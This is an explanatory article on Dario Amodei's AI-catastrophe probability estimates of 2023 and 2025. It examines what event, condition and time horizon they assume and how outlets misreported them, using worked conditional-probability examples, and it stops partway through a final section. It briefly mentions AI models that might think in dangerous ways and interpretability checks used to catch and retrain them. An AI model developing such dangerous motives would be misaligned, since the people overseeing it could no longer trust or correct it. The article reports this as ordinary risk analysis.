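# What Dario Amodei's AI catastrophe estimates of 10–25 percent (2023) and 25 percent (2025) assume, and what period they cover

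## What a probability of catastrophe has to specify

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He told the podcast host Logan Bartlett (2023), in *EP 82*, that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization was 10 to 25 percent. Two years later, he said at a conference in Washington that there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

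Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025) before he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023). Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world and often warns that such systems are dangerous. People therefore repeat its chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but they don't always give the same figure. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about human extinction, and Axios ran two explainers within days of each other. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gave Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent, while *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave it as 25 percent.

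Both estimates are usually quoted on their own, which leaves three questions open. The first is whether Amodei meant the risk given whatever people will actually do about safety, or the risk if they do no more than they do now. The second is what period the estimates cover, since a 25 percent chance of disaster by 2030 is a very different claim from a 25 percent chance at some point in the next two centuries. The third is whether he became more worried between 2023 and 2025 or just gave the same opinion as a single round number.

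### Event, condition and time horizon

Readers can check a probability of catastrophe later, or compare it with someone else's, only if they know which event the forecaster meant, what the forecaster took as given (the condition), and by when the event must happen to count (the time horizon). Changing any of these changes the probability, often by more than the difference between 10 and 25 percent.

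Suppose a doctor tells a sixty-year-old man with high blood pressure "20 percent", meaning his chance of a heart attack in the next ten years if he takes his tablets. (The numbers are invented.) She might say 6 percent if she counted only fatal heart attacks, 35 percent if he refused the tablets, or perhaps 3 percent if she looked two years ahead instead of ten. His chance of dying from any cause, with no time limit, is 100 percent with or without the tablets. She can give all these figures without changing her view of his health, because they refer to different events, treatments or periods.

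Lengthening the horizon can never lower the probability, because anything that could happen within two years could also happen within ten. Broadening the event can never lower it either, because the broader event includes every case of the narrower one. The chance of a fatal heart attack, for example, cannot exceed the chance of any heart attack. Changing the condition the estimate assumes can raise or lower the probability.

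The rule about broader events matters for the 2023 figure. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*, a podcast episode from the same month, quoted Amodei on something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Four months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported the same 10 to 25 percent as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". These are different events, because a collapse that wrecked governments and economies everywhere but left most people alive would count as the first and, on a natural reading, not as the second. Someone who puts the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent might put the chance of human extinction much lower, but cannot consistently put it higher.

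Estimates of AI risk can be more specific than this. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. His estimate specifies an event and a time period, so readers who disagree with it know what they are disagreeing about, but it still lacks an explicit condition.

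In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from various AI risks between 2025 and 2030, assuming that business continues on its current path. They gave 21.5 percent to harm from dangerous AI capabilities, the highest of the risks, and 12.8 percent to harm from false information, the lowest. Both numbers fall inside Amodei's 2023 range, but the experts were answering for a period of about five years, under a stated assumption, and with their own idea of what makes a harm catastrophic. The percentages alone therefore don't show whether Amodei would have answered their question the same way.

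### What people mean by p(doom)

Estimates like Amodei's are usually called "p(doom)", meaning the probability that AI causes some kind of catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in online communities that worry about AI, and it reached newspapers in 2023. It is a poor measure because there is no agreement on which event it refers to, what conditions it assumes or what period it covers.

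On the event, Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. On the rest, the fullest complaint comes from Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay arguing that people who care about the risk should drop the term altogether. King lists things that it can stand for:

- the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years
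- the chance that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years
- the chance that we die shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), supposing that somebody does
- the same, but for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability

King adds that there are about ten more, and that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI ever kills us. Some people also count nuclear war and climate change. A person's own reasoning may suggest one probability, but they may believe another after allowing for the fact that other sensible people disagree. They can honestly report either number, and listeners seldom ask which one it is.

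King's main worry is that these versions depend on different facts. Two people could give the same low p(doom) for the next ten years while disagreeing about whether AGI is likely. One might give a low number because today's language models seem unable to reach AGI, and the other because AGI seems likely but easy to control.

People who expect much the same outcome can also give very different probabilities of doom. One reader of King's essay replied with an imagined dialogue between Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take power away from humanity without necessarily killing anyone. Alice counts that as doom and says 90 percent, while Bob counts only killing and says 5 percent. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humanity will most likely stay in charge. Bob actually puts the loss of control at 95 percent and considers it an acceptable tradeoff.

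The numbers may still be useful, though they are rough. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, recently gave 10 to 20 percent and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner quotes him. Ambiguity is a separate fault from roughness. One can ask what would raise or lower even a wild guess if the event is well defined, but when it is undefined, even a careful estimate leaves the listener unsure what to do with it.

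Amodei gave the 2025 figure when asked directly for his p(doom), which Axios explained to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios, he began by saying "I really hate that term", then answered in terms of things going badly or well, so his figure does not necessarily use the definition of p(doom) that the question assumed.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

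Most of the difficulty in Amodei's figures lies in the condition, and here a little mathematics helps.

A **conditional estimate** is a probability that applies only if a stated condition is true. The doctor's 20 percent was conditional on the man taking his tablets, and her 35 percent on his refusing them. An **unconditional forecast** averages over every course events might take, weighted by how likely each is, including those in which people do more or less about the danger. If the doctor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he will keep taking the tablets, her unconditional forecast is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 35 = 26 percent. She should use that number to bet on what will happen to him, but it is a bad number for persuading him to take the tablets, because it averages the risks of the two choices he has.

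The same sum works for AI. List the courses of action that people might take, so that no two overlap and nothing is left off the list. Then:

P(catastrophe) = Σᵢ P(courseᵢ) × P(catastrophe | courseᵢ)

The upright bar means "given", and the Σ is an instruction to add up the products for every course on the list. In words, the unconditional probability is the chance of each course times the chance of catastrophe on that course, summed over all the courses. Here is an example, again with invented numbers, which are nobody's actual estimates:

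| Course of action | Chance that people take it | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more safety work than now | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| About as much as now | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Safety work stops | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| **All courses** | **100%** | | **25%** |

This forecaster's unconditional probability is 25 percent, and so is her estimate for the case where safety work continues at its present level. If she said only "25 percent" on stage, listeners could not tell which of the two she meant.

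A second forecaster might agree with her about how dangerous each course is but be more hopeful about what people will do. He gives 70 percent to far more safety work, 20 percent to the present level and 10 percent to a stop, which makes his unconditional forecast 15 percent. Two people can therefore hold identical views about the technology and still report different risks, because an unconditional forecast about AI is partly a forecast about governments, companies and voters. One person's unconditional forecast can also change from year to year because politics has changed, even if that person has learned nothing new about AI.

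The sum is a weighted average, so the unconditional forecast always lies between the lowest and highest conditional estimates.

The chance of catastrophe given more safety work differs from the effect of more safety work on that chance. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so people on strong drugs may have more heart attacks than people on weak ones, even if the drugs help everyone who takes them. Likewise, governments might spend heavily on AI safety only after a frightening accident, in which case heavy spending would be a sign of a dangerous world as well as a remedy for it. The formula still holds, but finding out how much good safety work does requires comparing the same world with and without it.

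### Four ways to read the figures

Amodei's percentages could be any of the following:

1. An unconditional forecast: the chance of catastrophe, all things considered, including whatever people end up doing about it.
2. An estimate given present safety efforts: the chance if that work carries on at about its current level.
3. An estimate given no further action: the chance if nobody does anything more to reduce the danger.
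4. An estimate given that somebody builds powerful AI: the chance if the technology arrives, setting aside the possibility that it never does.

"Powerful AI" is Amodei's term for systems that surpass top human experts in most fields and can act on their own. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that such a system can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and do them as a capable employee would, asking for clarification when necessary.

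What a listener should conclude from "25 percent" depends on which of these readings is right. If the estimate is unconditional, Amodei puts the overall risk at 25 percent. If he meant the risk if nobody does anything more, his overall estimate is probably lower, and it can't be higher as long as further safety work does not make matters worse. With the first forecaster's weights from the table, and chances of catastrophe of 2, 10 and 25 percent on the three courses, it would be just under 10 percent. If he meant the risk once powerful AI exists, a listener has to multiply 25 percent by the chance that anybody builds it. If that chance is 80 percent, the overall risk is 20 percent, ignoring the small risk from weaker systems. On this reading, the period covered might also start on the day the technology arrives instead of the day of the interview.

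The fourth reading can combine with the others, because it concerns what people build, while the second and third concern what people do about the danger. For example, someone giving an estimate could easily mean "if we build it, and if we go on as we are".

The second and third readings are also ambiguous. AI companies fix misbehaving models partly because customers dislike them, and it is not obvious whether "no further action" rules out those repairs. "Present efforts" might mean today's number of safety researchers or today's rate of growth in that number. Its meaning also depends on when the estimate was made. If Amodei had present efforts in mind on both occasions, the 2023 figure assumes the safety work of 2023 and the 2025 figure assumes that of 2025, and this change in assumption alone could make the two numbers differ or match.

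## Establishing what Amodei said in 2023 and 2025

Amodei gave both estimates in conversations that were mostly about other things, and most people know them from news stories. The stories usually get the percentages roughly right, but they are less accurate about which outcomes the percentages refer to, and one adds a condition that is not in Amodei's quoted words.

### The podcast of October 2023

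Logan Bartlett, the podcast's host, is a software investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. His episode with Amodei came out on 6 October 2023 and runs for an hour and 49 minutes. They discussed how Amodei joined and left OpenAI, Amazon's investment in Anthropic, whether to pause AI progress, and what he expected from the industry in 2024. Two chapter titles in the episode listing refer to catastrophe. "Will AI destroy humanity?" starts at 59:25 and lasts 35 seconds, and "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts at 1:38:03 and lasts just under three minutes.

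The 2023 figure very probably comes from the later chapter. Its title fits, and the earlier chapter's 35 seconds is not long for Amodei to give a range, give the matching range for a good outcome and explain which dangers he is counting. The location matters because the meaning of an answer depends on the question. If Bartlett had asked whether AI would destroy humanity and Amodei had replied "10 to 25 percent", it would be reasonable to think he meant extinction. But chapter titles are for navigation and needn't match what the host asked, and the press accounts quote Amodei's answer without Bartlett's question.

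The Blaze, an American conservative news site, printed the fullest version of the answer in *Google invests $2 billion in AI company*. Amodei told Bartlett he thought the chance "might be somewhere between 10 percent and 25 percent" that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

Amodei called the number "my chance", presenting it as his own degree of belief rather than the output of a model or an official Anthropic forecast. "Something" leaves the cause unspecified. "On the scale of human civilization" indicates the size of the disaster but not the number of deaths. "Might be somewhere between" makes even the range tentative. He gave no year in that sentence, and he didn't say "if". The only date near it is in the episode's title, which mentions predictions "Through 2030", but the title covers the whole conversation, and the episode description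 presents the predictions as about the AI industry.

NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), from a conservative site that monitors the media, quotes Amodei slightly differently from The Blaze. It has "[The] chance" instead of "my chance", and "somewhat 10 to 25 percent" instead of "somewhere between". The square brackets mean that an editor supplied "The", and "somewhat" looks like a mishearing of "somewhere", so The Blaze's version is probably closer to what Amodei said. Both versions describe the event in identical words, which Newcomer had already printed by 17 October, eight days before NewsBusters.

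That early date is reassuring, because the late-October stories are probably not independent of one another. The Blaze took its account from the Daily Mail. The Blaze, NewsBusters and the news site IBTimes UK also quote another of Amodei's remarks with an ellipsis in the same place, which suggests that they all copied from one article. If at most one of the three listened to the recording, their agreement is weak evidence that the quotation is accurate.

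Amodei also gave the chance of a good outcome. The Blaze quotes him as saying "That means there is a 75 percent to 90 percent chance" that the technology "is developed and everything goes fine". NewsBusters starts the same sentence with "There's", and IBTimes UK with "I do believe that there is". The published quotations don't settle which he said. "That means" would mean he was only subtracting his 10–25 percent estimate from 100, while "I do believe" would mean he was offering the good outcome as something he holds in its own right, perhaps to reassure people.

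With either opening, the second range is exactly 100 percent minus the first, so Amodei was dividing the future into a civilization-scale catastrophe and "fine", with nothing in between. He can hardly have meant that an AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred thousand people but left civilization standing would count as fine, though his words literally imply it. The second range is better read as a loose description of the remaining probability than as a considered forecast of how likely AI is to turn out well. The words "is developed" still bear on whether his estimate assumes that somebody builds the technology.

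The remark with the shared ellipsis is about AI's benefits. Amodei said that if "we can avoid the downsides", he didn't think curing cancer, lengthening human life or solving problems like mental illness was beyond what AI could do. The Blaze presents this as a qualification of his estimate, and NewsBusters places it directly after the 75 to 90 percent figure. But it may come from the episode's last chapter, on his optimistic outlook, which begins almost seven minutes after the chapter on probability. If so, he was answering a different question, and the outlets joined the two answers.

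IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that catastrophe could come from failures of the model itself, misuse by people, organisations or states, or conflict that the model provokes among them. He had given a similar number three months earlier, telling an interviewer there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023).

The commonly cited 2023 wording therefore comes from press quotations. Readers can find the exact exchange, including Bartlett's question, in the recording from 1:38:03 or in the transcript on the podcast app Metacast.

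### The summit of September 2025

The setting of the second statement is easier to establish because the news company Axios, which hosted the event, also reported on it. Amodei spoke at the Axios AI+ DC Summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, Axios' co-founder and chief executive, opened the day by interviewing him, according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025). Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, was on stage with them.

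Catastrophe seems to have been a small part of the conversation. In its list of the summit's main points, Axios (2025) credited Amodei with saying that American chips may be the country's only advantage over China in AI, and that AI's ability to displace jobs is advancing quickly. The list doesn't include his 25 percent estimate, which Axios reported in a separate story. That story is the main source for the 2025 figure.

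VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom), and Axios paraphrased the question in two ways. In its story, Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In a post on X the same day, it wrote that VandeHei had asked for the probability "that AI ends in disaster". These are different events, because a disaster need not destroy humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, but the published quotations don't include a reason or a definition of his own.

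He then said, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly", and also gave a "75% chance that things go really, really well". The post on X and the TechRadar article that embeds it, *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, both have the first sentence in this form. Axios dropped "I think" from its headline, which makes the estimate sound a little firmer than it was.

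Amodei's 2025 wording is vaguer than his 2023 wording, which at least indicated the size of the disaster. "Really, really badly" gives no size. "Something goes wrong," from 2023, most naturally describes an event, such as an engineered pandemic or a war, while "things go badly," from 2025, describes the overall outcome and could easily include a slow slide into dictatorship with no single catastrophic event. Amodei may not have intended this distinction, since people don't choose every word carefully on stage. But the 2025 wording alone doesn't identify a specific event.

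Amodei also changed his description of the good outcome from "fine" to "really, really well", which is a higher standard. The percentages again add up to 100, so taken literally, they leave no chance of a mixed outcome. As in 2023, it is more plausible that he was describing two broad futures in round numbers.

Neither Amodei nor VandeHei attaches a date to the 25 percent in the published quotations. The dates mentioned elsewhere in the session concerned employment. Clark spoke of the disruption that Anthropic expected "in the next five years", and Amodei warned that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*. Amodei is not on record as giving a 25 percent chance of disaster within five years, though a reader who saw these numbers in the same write-up might combine them that way.

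Windows Central worked from the YouTube recording of the session and quotes it at greater length than Axios did. The long passages are about other subjects:

- retraining workers, which Amodei thought had "real limits" but was better than nothing
- taxing AI companies to support people during the transition
- Claude writing the "vast majority" of the code that supports it and goes into designing the next Claude
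- research that looks inside AI models to find out what motivates them

The last of these came up when VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster. Clark replied, "We worry a lot about that", and compared the research to giving the models an MRI scan, so that Anthropic could retrain any found to think in dangerous ways. Windows Central attributes the MRI comparison to Amodei in its own text, but then quotes Clark making it. Both men may have used it, but it is safer to conclude that the outlet mixed up the speakers even though it drew on the recording.

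For the 25 percent figure, Windows Central only reproduces Axios's post. The published record of the exchange about p(doom) therefore consists of two paraphrases of the question and three short quotations from Amodei, reported by Axios, whose chief executive, VandeHei, was interviewing him. There is little reason to doubt the quotations, but the paraphrases may not match what VandeHei asked, especially the one about destroying humanity, which Axios offered to readers as an explanation of the term.

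### How retellings changed the words

This table compares what Amodei said with how several outlets described it, in most cases in their headlines or opening lines.

| Speaker or outlet | Number | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei, 2023** | 10 to 25 percent | something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| The Blaze | one in four | AI "destroying humanity" |
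| NewsBusters | one in four | AI "wiping out humanity" |
| IBTimes UK | as high as 25 percent | AI "destroying the world" |
| **Amodei, 2025** | 25 percent | things going "really, really badly" |
| TechRadar | 25 percent | a "society-ending disaster" |
| Windows Central | 25 percent | AI that "could threaten job losses and security risks" |

The simplest error is to replace the range with its upper end. Amodei said 10 to 25 percent in 2023, but The Blaze and NewsBusters both reported this as "one in four." The Blaze used that figure in its headline, though its text says "between a 10 and 25 percent chance" and later quotes Amodei's own sentence. NewsBusters quotes the range one paragraph after calling it one in four. Anybody who read to the end could correct the mistake, but many people see only the headline. The mistake also hides the difference between his two statements, since a reader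 who thinks he said 25 percent in 2023 will see nothing new in his 2025 estimate.

IBTimes UK's "as high as 25 per cent" gives the upper end of the range correctly but omits the lower end. The article is less reliable about the event being estimated. It puts "destroying the world" in quotation marks in a sentence about what Amodei says, as though the phrase were his. The longer quotations in the other accounts don't contain it, and IBTimes UK's next sentence quotes him talking about civilization.

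All three outlets reported a civilization-scale catastrophe as the end of humanity or of the world. This exaggerates Amodei's position, because extinction is a narrower event and he may think it much less likely. Campaigners did the same. IBTimes UK quotes Control AI, a group that works on reducing AI's risks, complaining that the firms shaping regulation "thought there was a chance that their products will kill you all". Amodei didn't say that, though he may believe it, since a civilization-scale catastrophe doesn't exclude extinction.

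NewsBusters made a more consequential change by adding the word "unchecked". It reported Amodei as saying that the "unchecked growth" of AI could lead to humanity's downfall, but the word is in the outlet's paraphrase and not in any of its quotations from him. If he had said it, his estimate would appear to assume that nobody does anything to restrain the technology. NewsBusters seems to use such language habitually. Two paragraphs later, the article uses "unchecked AI growth" for the subject of its parent organisation's coverage, and then describes a German competition official as worried about AI's "uncontrolled growth", although the official's quoted remarks are about the market power of large companies. Most likely, the writer described Amodei's worry in the site's usual terms, without meaning to say anything about what his probability assumed.

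The headline on the same article calls Amodei an "Ex-ChatGPT Researcher", but he had left OpenAI by 2021, when he founded Anthropic, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The error doesn't affect the estimate, but it is a reason not to rely on the outlet's paraphrases. NewsBusters did get the date of the interview right. IBTimes UK wrote that he had spoken to the podcast "last week", and The Blaze, following the Daily Mail, wrote that he had made the claim "earlier this week", when the episode was about three weeks old. The mistake makes it look as if he issued his warning just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which was due the following week and he was expected to attend. He gave the interview, a long conversation with an investor, before any of that coverage.

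The 2025 statement was less precise than the 2023 one, and the outlets added detail to it. TechRadar's Eric Hal Schwartz wrote that by "really, really badly" Amodei "means" threats to societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes. This is a sensible guess and resembles the dangers Amodei listed in 2023, but Schwartz quotes nothing from the session to support it. He also describes Amodei as speaking "blithely" and seeming unconcerned, but leaves out that Amodei objected to the term p(doom) before answering. That objection makes Amodei sound more reluctant to discuss the question than unconcerned about it.

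Windows Central's headline, by contrast, makes the statement too mild. Amodei did not give job losses a one-in-four chance. According to Axios, he said in the same interview that a white-collar "bloodbath" was uncertain but "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt it had to warn people, and he gave no percentage for it in the quoted remarks. The Windows Central article also says his earlier prediction covered up to half of white-collar jobs, but Axios reports it as half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, a much smaller number. Windows Central then explains the 25 percent by saying that Amodei sees a 75 percent chance that AI won't doom us, which is weaker than what he claimed, since a mediocre future would also avoid doom.

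Even an accurate quotation of Amodei's 2025 statement can mislead readers. In September 2026, Axios quoted "really, really badly" correctly, but used it to show that influential people had long shared the position of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. The quotation came after Geoffrey Hinton's odds of extinction and Elon Musk's estimate of the risk. Most readers would take Amodei's 25 percent as another extinction estimate, perhaps even one for the next ten years, although he specified neither extinction nor a decade. Scribner, writing for Axios the same day, was closer to the 2023 wording with "a 10%-25% chance of a catastrophic outcome", but gave no year, so readers could not tell that the estimate was almost three years old and that Amodei had since given another.

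## Testing whether the figures assume present safety efforts

Amodei stated no condition in either published answer, such as "if we carry on like this" or "if governments do nothing", so any condition would have to be one he assumed without stating. Going by the words alone, both figures are most likely unconditional forecasts, rough guesses that already allow for whatever people will do about the danger. The case for this reading is decent but not overwhelming, and a remark he made in 2026 about the number counts against it.

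### Why a bare percentage sounds unconditional

Listeners expect a speaker to mention any important condition that a probability depends on. If a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain and mentions no conditions, they take the number to cover every way the day might go. A doctor who told her patient "you have a 35 percent chance of a heart attack" would mislead him if she meant "should you refuse the tablets".

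Amodei stated no condition with either estimate, which is some evidence that he had none in mind, since others have attached conditions to their estimates in a few words. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several examples. Paul Christiano, who invented one of the main methods for training chatbots, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die "within 10 years of building powerful AI". Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called extinction a coin toss, "especially given the approach we are taking right now".

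It is only some evidence, because people often leave the condition out of a warning. A passenger who shouts "you're going to hit that wall" means that the car will hit it unless the driver does something. She shouts because she expects the driver to brake, so she isn't giving her considered view of how the journey will end. A forecast of rain has no such unstated condition, because nobody can do anything about the rain. AI is more like the car, and some of the people Amodei was addressing in Washington were in a position to change its course.

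Still, his answers don't sound much like the passenger's. If she told the driver "there's a 25 percent chance you'll hit that wall", she would be unsure what would happen, in large part because she was unsure what the driver would do.

Journalists have added conditions of their own. After reporting the 2025 figure, Windows Central's writer said governments need to step in "if that number is ever going to come down", thereby treating 25 percent as the risk at the present level of effort. Axios described Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a warning of civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". That phrase is Axios' own and describes the essay, so it doesn't show what Amodei meant by the 25 percent figure four months earlier.

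Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that "conditional framing" varies between estimates and advises caution in comparing them.

### The case for an unconditional forecast

In 2023, Amodei described his estimate as "my chance that something goes" catastrophically wrong. People use such wording for what they expect to happen, all things considered. It would be an odd way to introduce a hypothetical estimate that assumes safety work stays fixed or stops.

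The similar number Amodei had given Fortune that July supports the same conclusion. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that the interviewer, Jeremy Kahn, asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI, and that he began his answer with "My guess is that things will go really well". A guess about how things will go has to include a guess about what people will do, so he would not have been answering Kahn's question if he had assumed that nobody would do anything about the risks.

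After giving the risk, Amodei added that "it's incumbent on us to make sure that doesn't happen". This could suggest that the percentage is the risk if people don't act, but it is also consistent with an estimate that already allows for their likely efforts. A father might put the chance of his family missing an early flight at 15 percent, allowing for the fact that they usually get up when the alarm goes off, and still tell them that it's up to them to get up.

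The percentages for good and bad outcomes add up to 100 on both occasions, but this is not further evidence for the unconditional reading, because conditional probabilities also add up to 100 when the condition is the same for both. If the doctor's patient has a 35 percent chance of a heart attack without the tablets, he has a 65 percent chance of avoiding one without them.

The best evidence against the unconditional reading comes from the June 2026 Bloomberg film *Inside Anthropic*. In it, Emily Chang (2026) reminded Amodei that he had given a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational collapse" (her phrase) and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. He did not dispute the range. He said the probability came from a "very straightforward recipe": the technology itself, the existence of many countries, and the existence of many companies, with new ones appearing if the old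 ones left a gap. He then brought up Anthropic's safety work as a separate matter, saying that half of what the company does is try to reduce the risk. When Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, he agreed that 25 percent "is too high" and said the goal was to make it "much, much lower".

One natural reading of his explanation is that technology and competition produce the 10 to 25 percent risk, and safety work then lowers it. The estimate would then be a starting point that leaves out at least some future safety work. However, he gave this explanation almost three years after the estimate, when an interviewer read the number back to him, and listing the causes of a danger doesn't show what an estimate of it assumes. A road engineer, for example, can say that speed, alcohol and bad weather cause crashes while quoting a death rate that already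 reflects seat belts.

Amodei's airline comparison also makes it less clear whether his figures assume present safety efforts. He told Chang that an airline could be ten times safer than its competitors and still be unable to guarantee that its planes would never crash, and he said of the risk from AI that "it's never going to be zero". He was talking about the danger that remains after people have taken precautions, which is what an unconditional forecast measures. Wanting to lower a probability also doesn't show that it leaves out future efforts, because people can lower an unconditional forecast by doing more than the forecaster expected.

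### Doubt about people and doubt about the technology

If the 2023 figure is unconditional, the range of 10 to 25 percent may reflect uncertainty about how hard AI is to control or how easily terrorists could misuse it. It could equally reflect uncertainty about what governments and companies will do.

Take an example with invented numbers. A forecaster thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if people take strong safety action and 40 percent if they take weak action, and she is quite sure of both numbers. Write *s* for the chance that people take strong action. Her unconditional forecast, in percent, is then

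5*s* + 40(1 − *s*) = 40 − 35*s*

This comes to 10 percent if *s* is 30/35, or 6/7, which means she thinks strong action is about 86 percent likely. It comes to 25 percent if *s* is 15/35, or 3/7, which is about 43 percent. She could therefore say "somewhere between 10 and 25 percent" without having any doubts about the technology, because her only uncertainty would be whether the chance of strong action is as low as 43 percent or as high as 86 percent.

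A second forecaster could give the same range for a different reason. He is certain that the chance of strong action is 6/7, and he agrees that weak action would carry a 40 percent risk, but he doesn't know how well strong action would work. His forecast is 10 percent if strong action leaves a 5 percent risk, and 25 percent if it leaves a 22.5 percent risk. He worries that people will try hard and fail, so he would want to spend money on research, whereas the first forecaster worries that they won't try, so she would want to spend it on politics.

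Amodei has expressed both kinds of doubt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether our "social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough for what is coming, a doubt about people as well as technology. But he didn't say in his 2023 answer how much of the 10–25 percent range comes from each.

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think giving a single probability is "defeatist" and would prefer several, each assuming a different response from society. They distinguish sharply between a person who has a high p(doom) because the world can't prevent a catastrophe and one who thinks the world could but won't. In the example above, a forecaster who gives 25 percent because she expects weak action is mostly the second kind of pessimist, since she believes strong action would cut the risk to 5 percent.

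The 2023 range is probably a single uncertain estimate rather than two conditional ones, with 10 percent for a world that handles AI well and 25 percent for one that handles it badly. Amodei said that his chance "might be somewhere between" the two numbers, which is how people talk about one quantity they are unsure of. Someone describing two scenarios would have said which number belonged to which.

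### Present efforts, frozen or growing

If Amodei did have present safety efforts in mind, he could have meant that the amount of safety work stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate. The difference matters a great deal when the danger is growing too.

"If present efforts continue" can mean that efforts stay at their current level or that they keep growing at their current rate. Suppose a town lies on a river that rises a little faster every year. The town employs ten people to build up the embankment and has been hiring two more each year. Ten workers would keep up with the river for a while and then fall behind, but if the town kept hiring, the embankment might well stay ahead of the water. Two residents asked about the risk of a flood "if present efforts continue" could therefore give very different answers, depending on which meaning they assumed.

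For AI, the frozen sense means that the number of safety researchers, the budgets and the laws stay as they were on the day of the interview, while the models keep getting more capable. In the growing sense, safety work expands as an informed person would have expected at the time.

Amodei is very unlikely to have assumed frozen safety efforts in October 2023. The British government had already called its AI Safety Summit for the following month. By the time he gave his estimate on The Logan Bartlett Show, he and Bartlett had spent seven minutes on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and moved on to his testimony before Congress, according to the show's chapter list. Under that policy, the company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, so keeping it in force would make safety work grow. To estimate the risk with efforts frozen, Amodei would have had to imagine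 his company breaking its promises, and he would surely have mentioned that.

It is much more plausible that the figures assume safety efforts will grow as expected. People who talk about where things are heading usually include the trends they can already see, and Amodei seems to think about regulation in this way. In his 2026 essay, he sees "a decent chance" that much more significant action will eventually be warranted, if stronger evidence of concrete danger appears, though warranted action may not be taken. The remarks in Chang's film also fit this reading, as a description of the risk if the race continues and safety work proceeds roughly as expected, an outcome Anthropic hopes to improve on.

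An estimate that assumes safety work grows as expected is close to an unconditional forecast, but an unconditional forecast also has to allow for surprises. In another invented example, safety work has a 60 percent chance of growing as expected, with a risk of 15 percent; a 20 percent chance of collapsing, with a risk of 60 percent; and a 20 percent chance of growing much faster than expected, with a risk of 5 percent. The unconditional forecast is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 22 percent. This is higher than 15 percent because a collapse would add 45 points to the risk, while the equally likely faster growth would remove only 10.

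Someone who says "15 percent" while picturing the expected course of safety efforts may agree about everything with someone who says "22 percent" after averaging over all the possible courses. Both numbers fit inside Amodei's 2023 range. His wording doesn't show which method he used, and he may not have known himself, since few people answering a question on a podcast stop to weigh unexpected outcomes. The choice between these two readings matters less than whether he assumed that safety efforts would stay at their present level, because in that case his real forecast could be far lower than the number he gave.

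### If nobody does anything more

The main reason to think Amodei was estimating the risk with no further safety work at all is that a warning is most useful when it describes what happens if people ignore it. The phrase "incumbent on us" slightly supports this reading. The word "unchecked" doesn't support it, because NewsBusters added that word when paraphrasing the 2023 answer.

The other half of what Amodei said counts against this reading. If 25 percent were the chance of disaster with no further action, there would be a 75 percent chance of things going "really, really well" even if Anthropic and its competitors disbanded their safety teams and legislators did nothing more. It would be strange for Amodei to be that optimistic, because he founded a company on the belief that AI needs careful handling and told Chang that half of its work goes into reducing the risk.

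The least likely of the four readings is that 25 percent is the risk if nobody does anything to reduce it. This reading is possible, since a person could reasonably devote a career to reducing a risk that large. But when Chang compared the risk to boarding a plane, Amodei could have told her that the figure assumed nobody did anything and that he expected the real risk to be far smaller. That answer would have been reassuring and good for business. Instead, he agreed with her that the number was too high.

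### If somebody builds it

Amodei might also have been assuming that somebody builds powerful AI. His 2023 description of the good outcome suggests this, since he gave a 75 to 90 percent chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine", in the version The Blaze printed.

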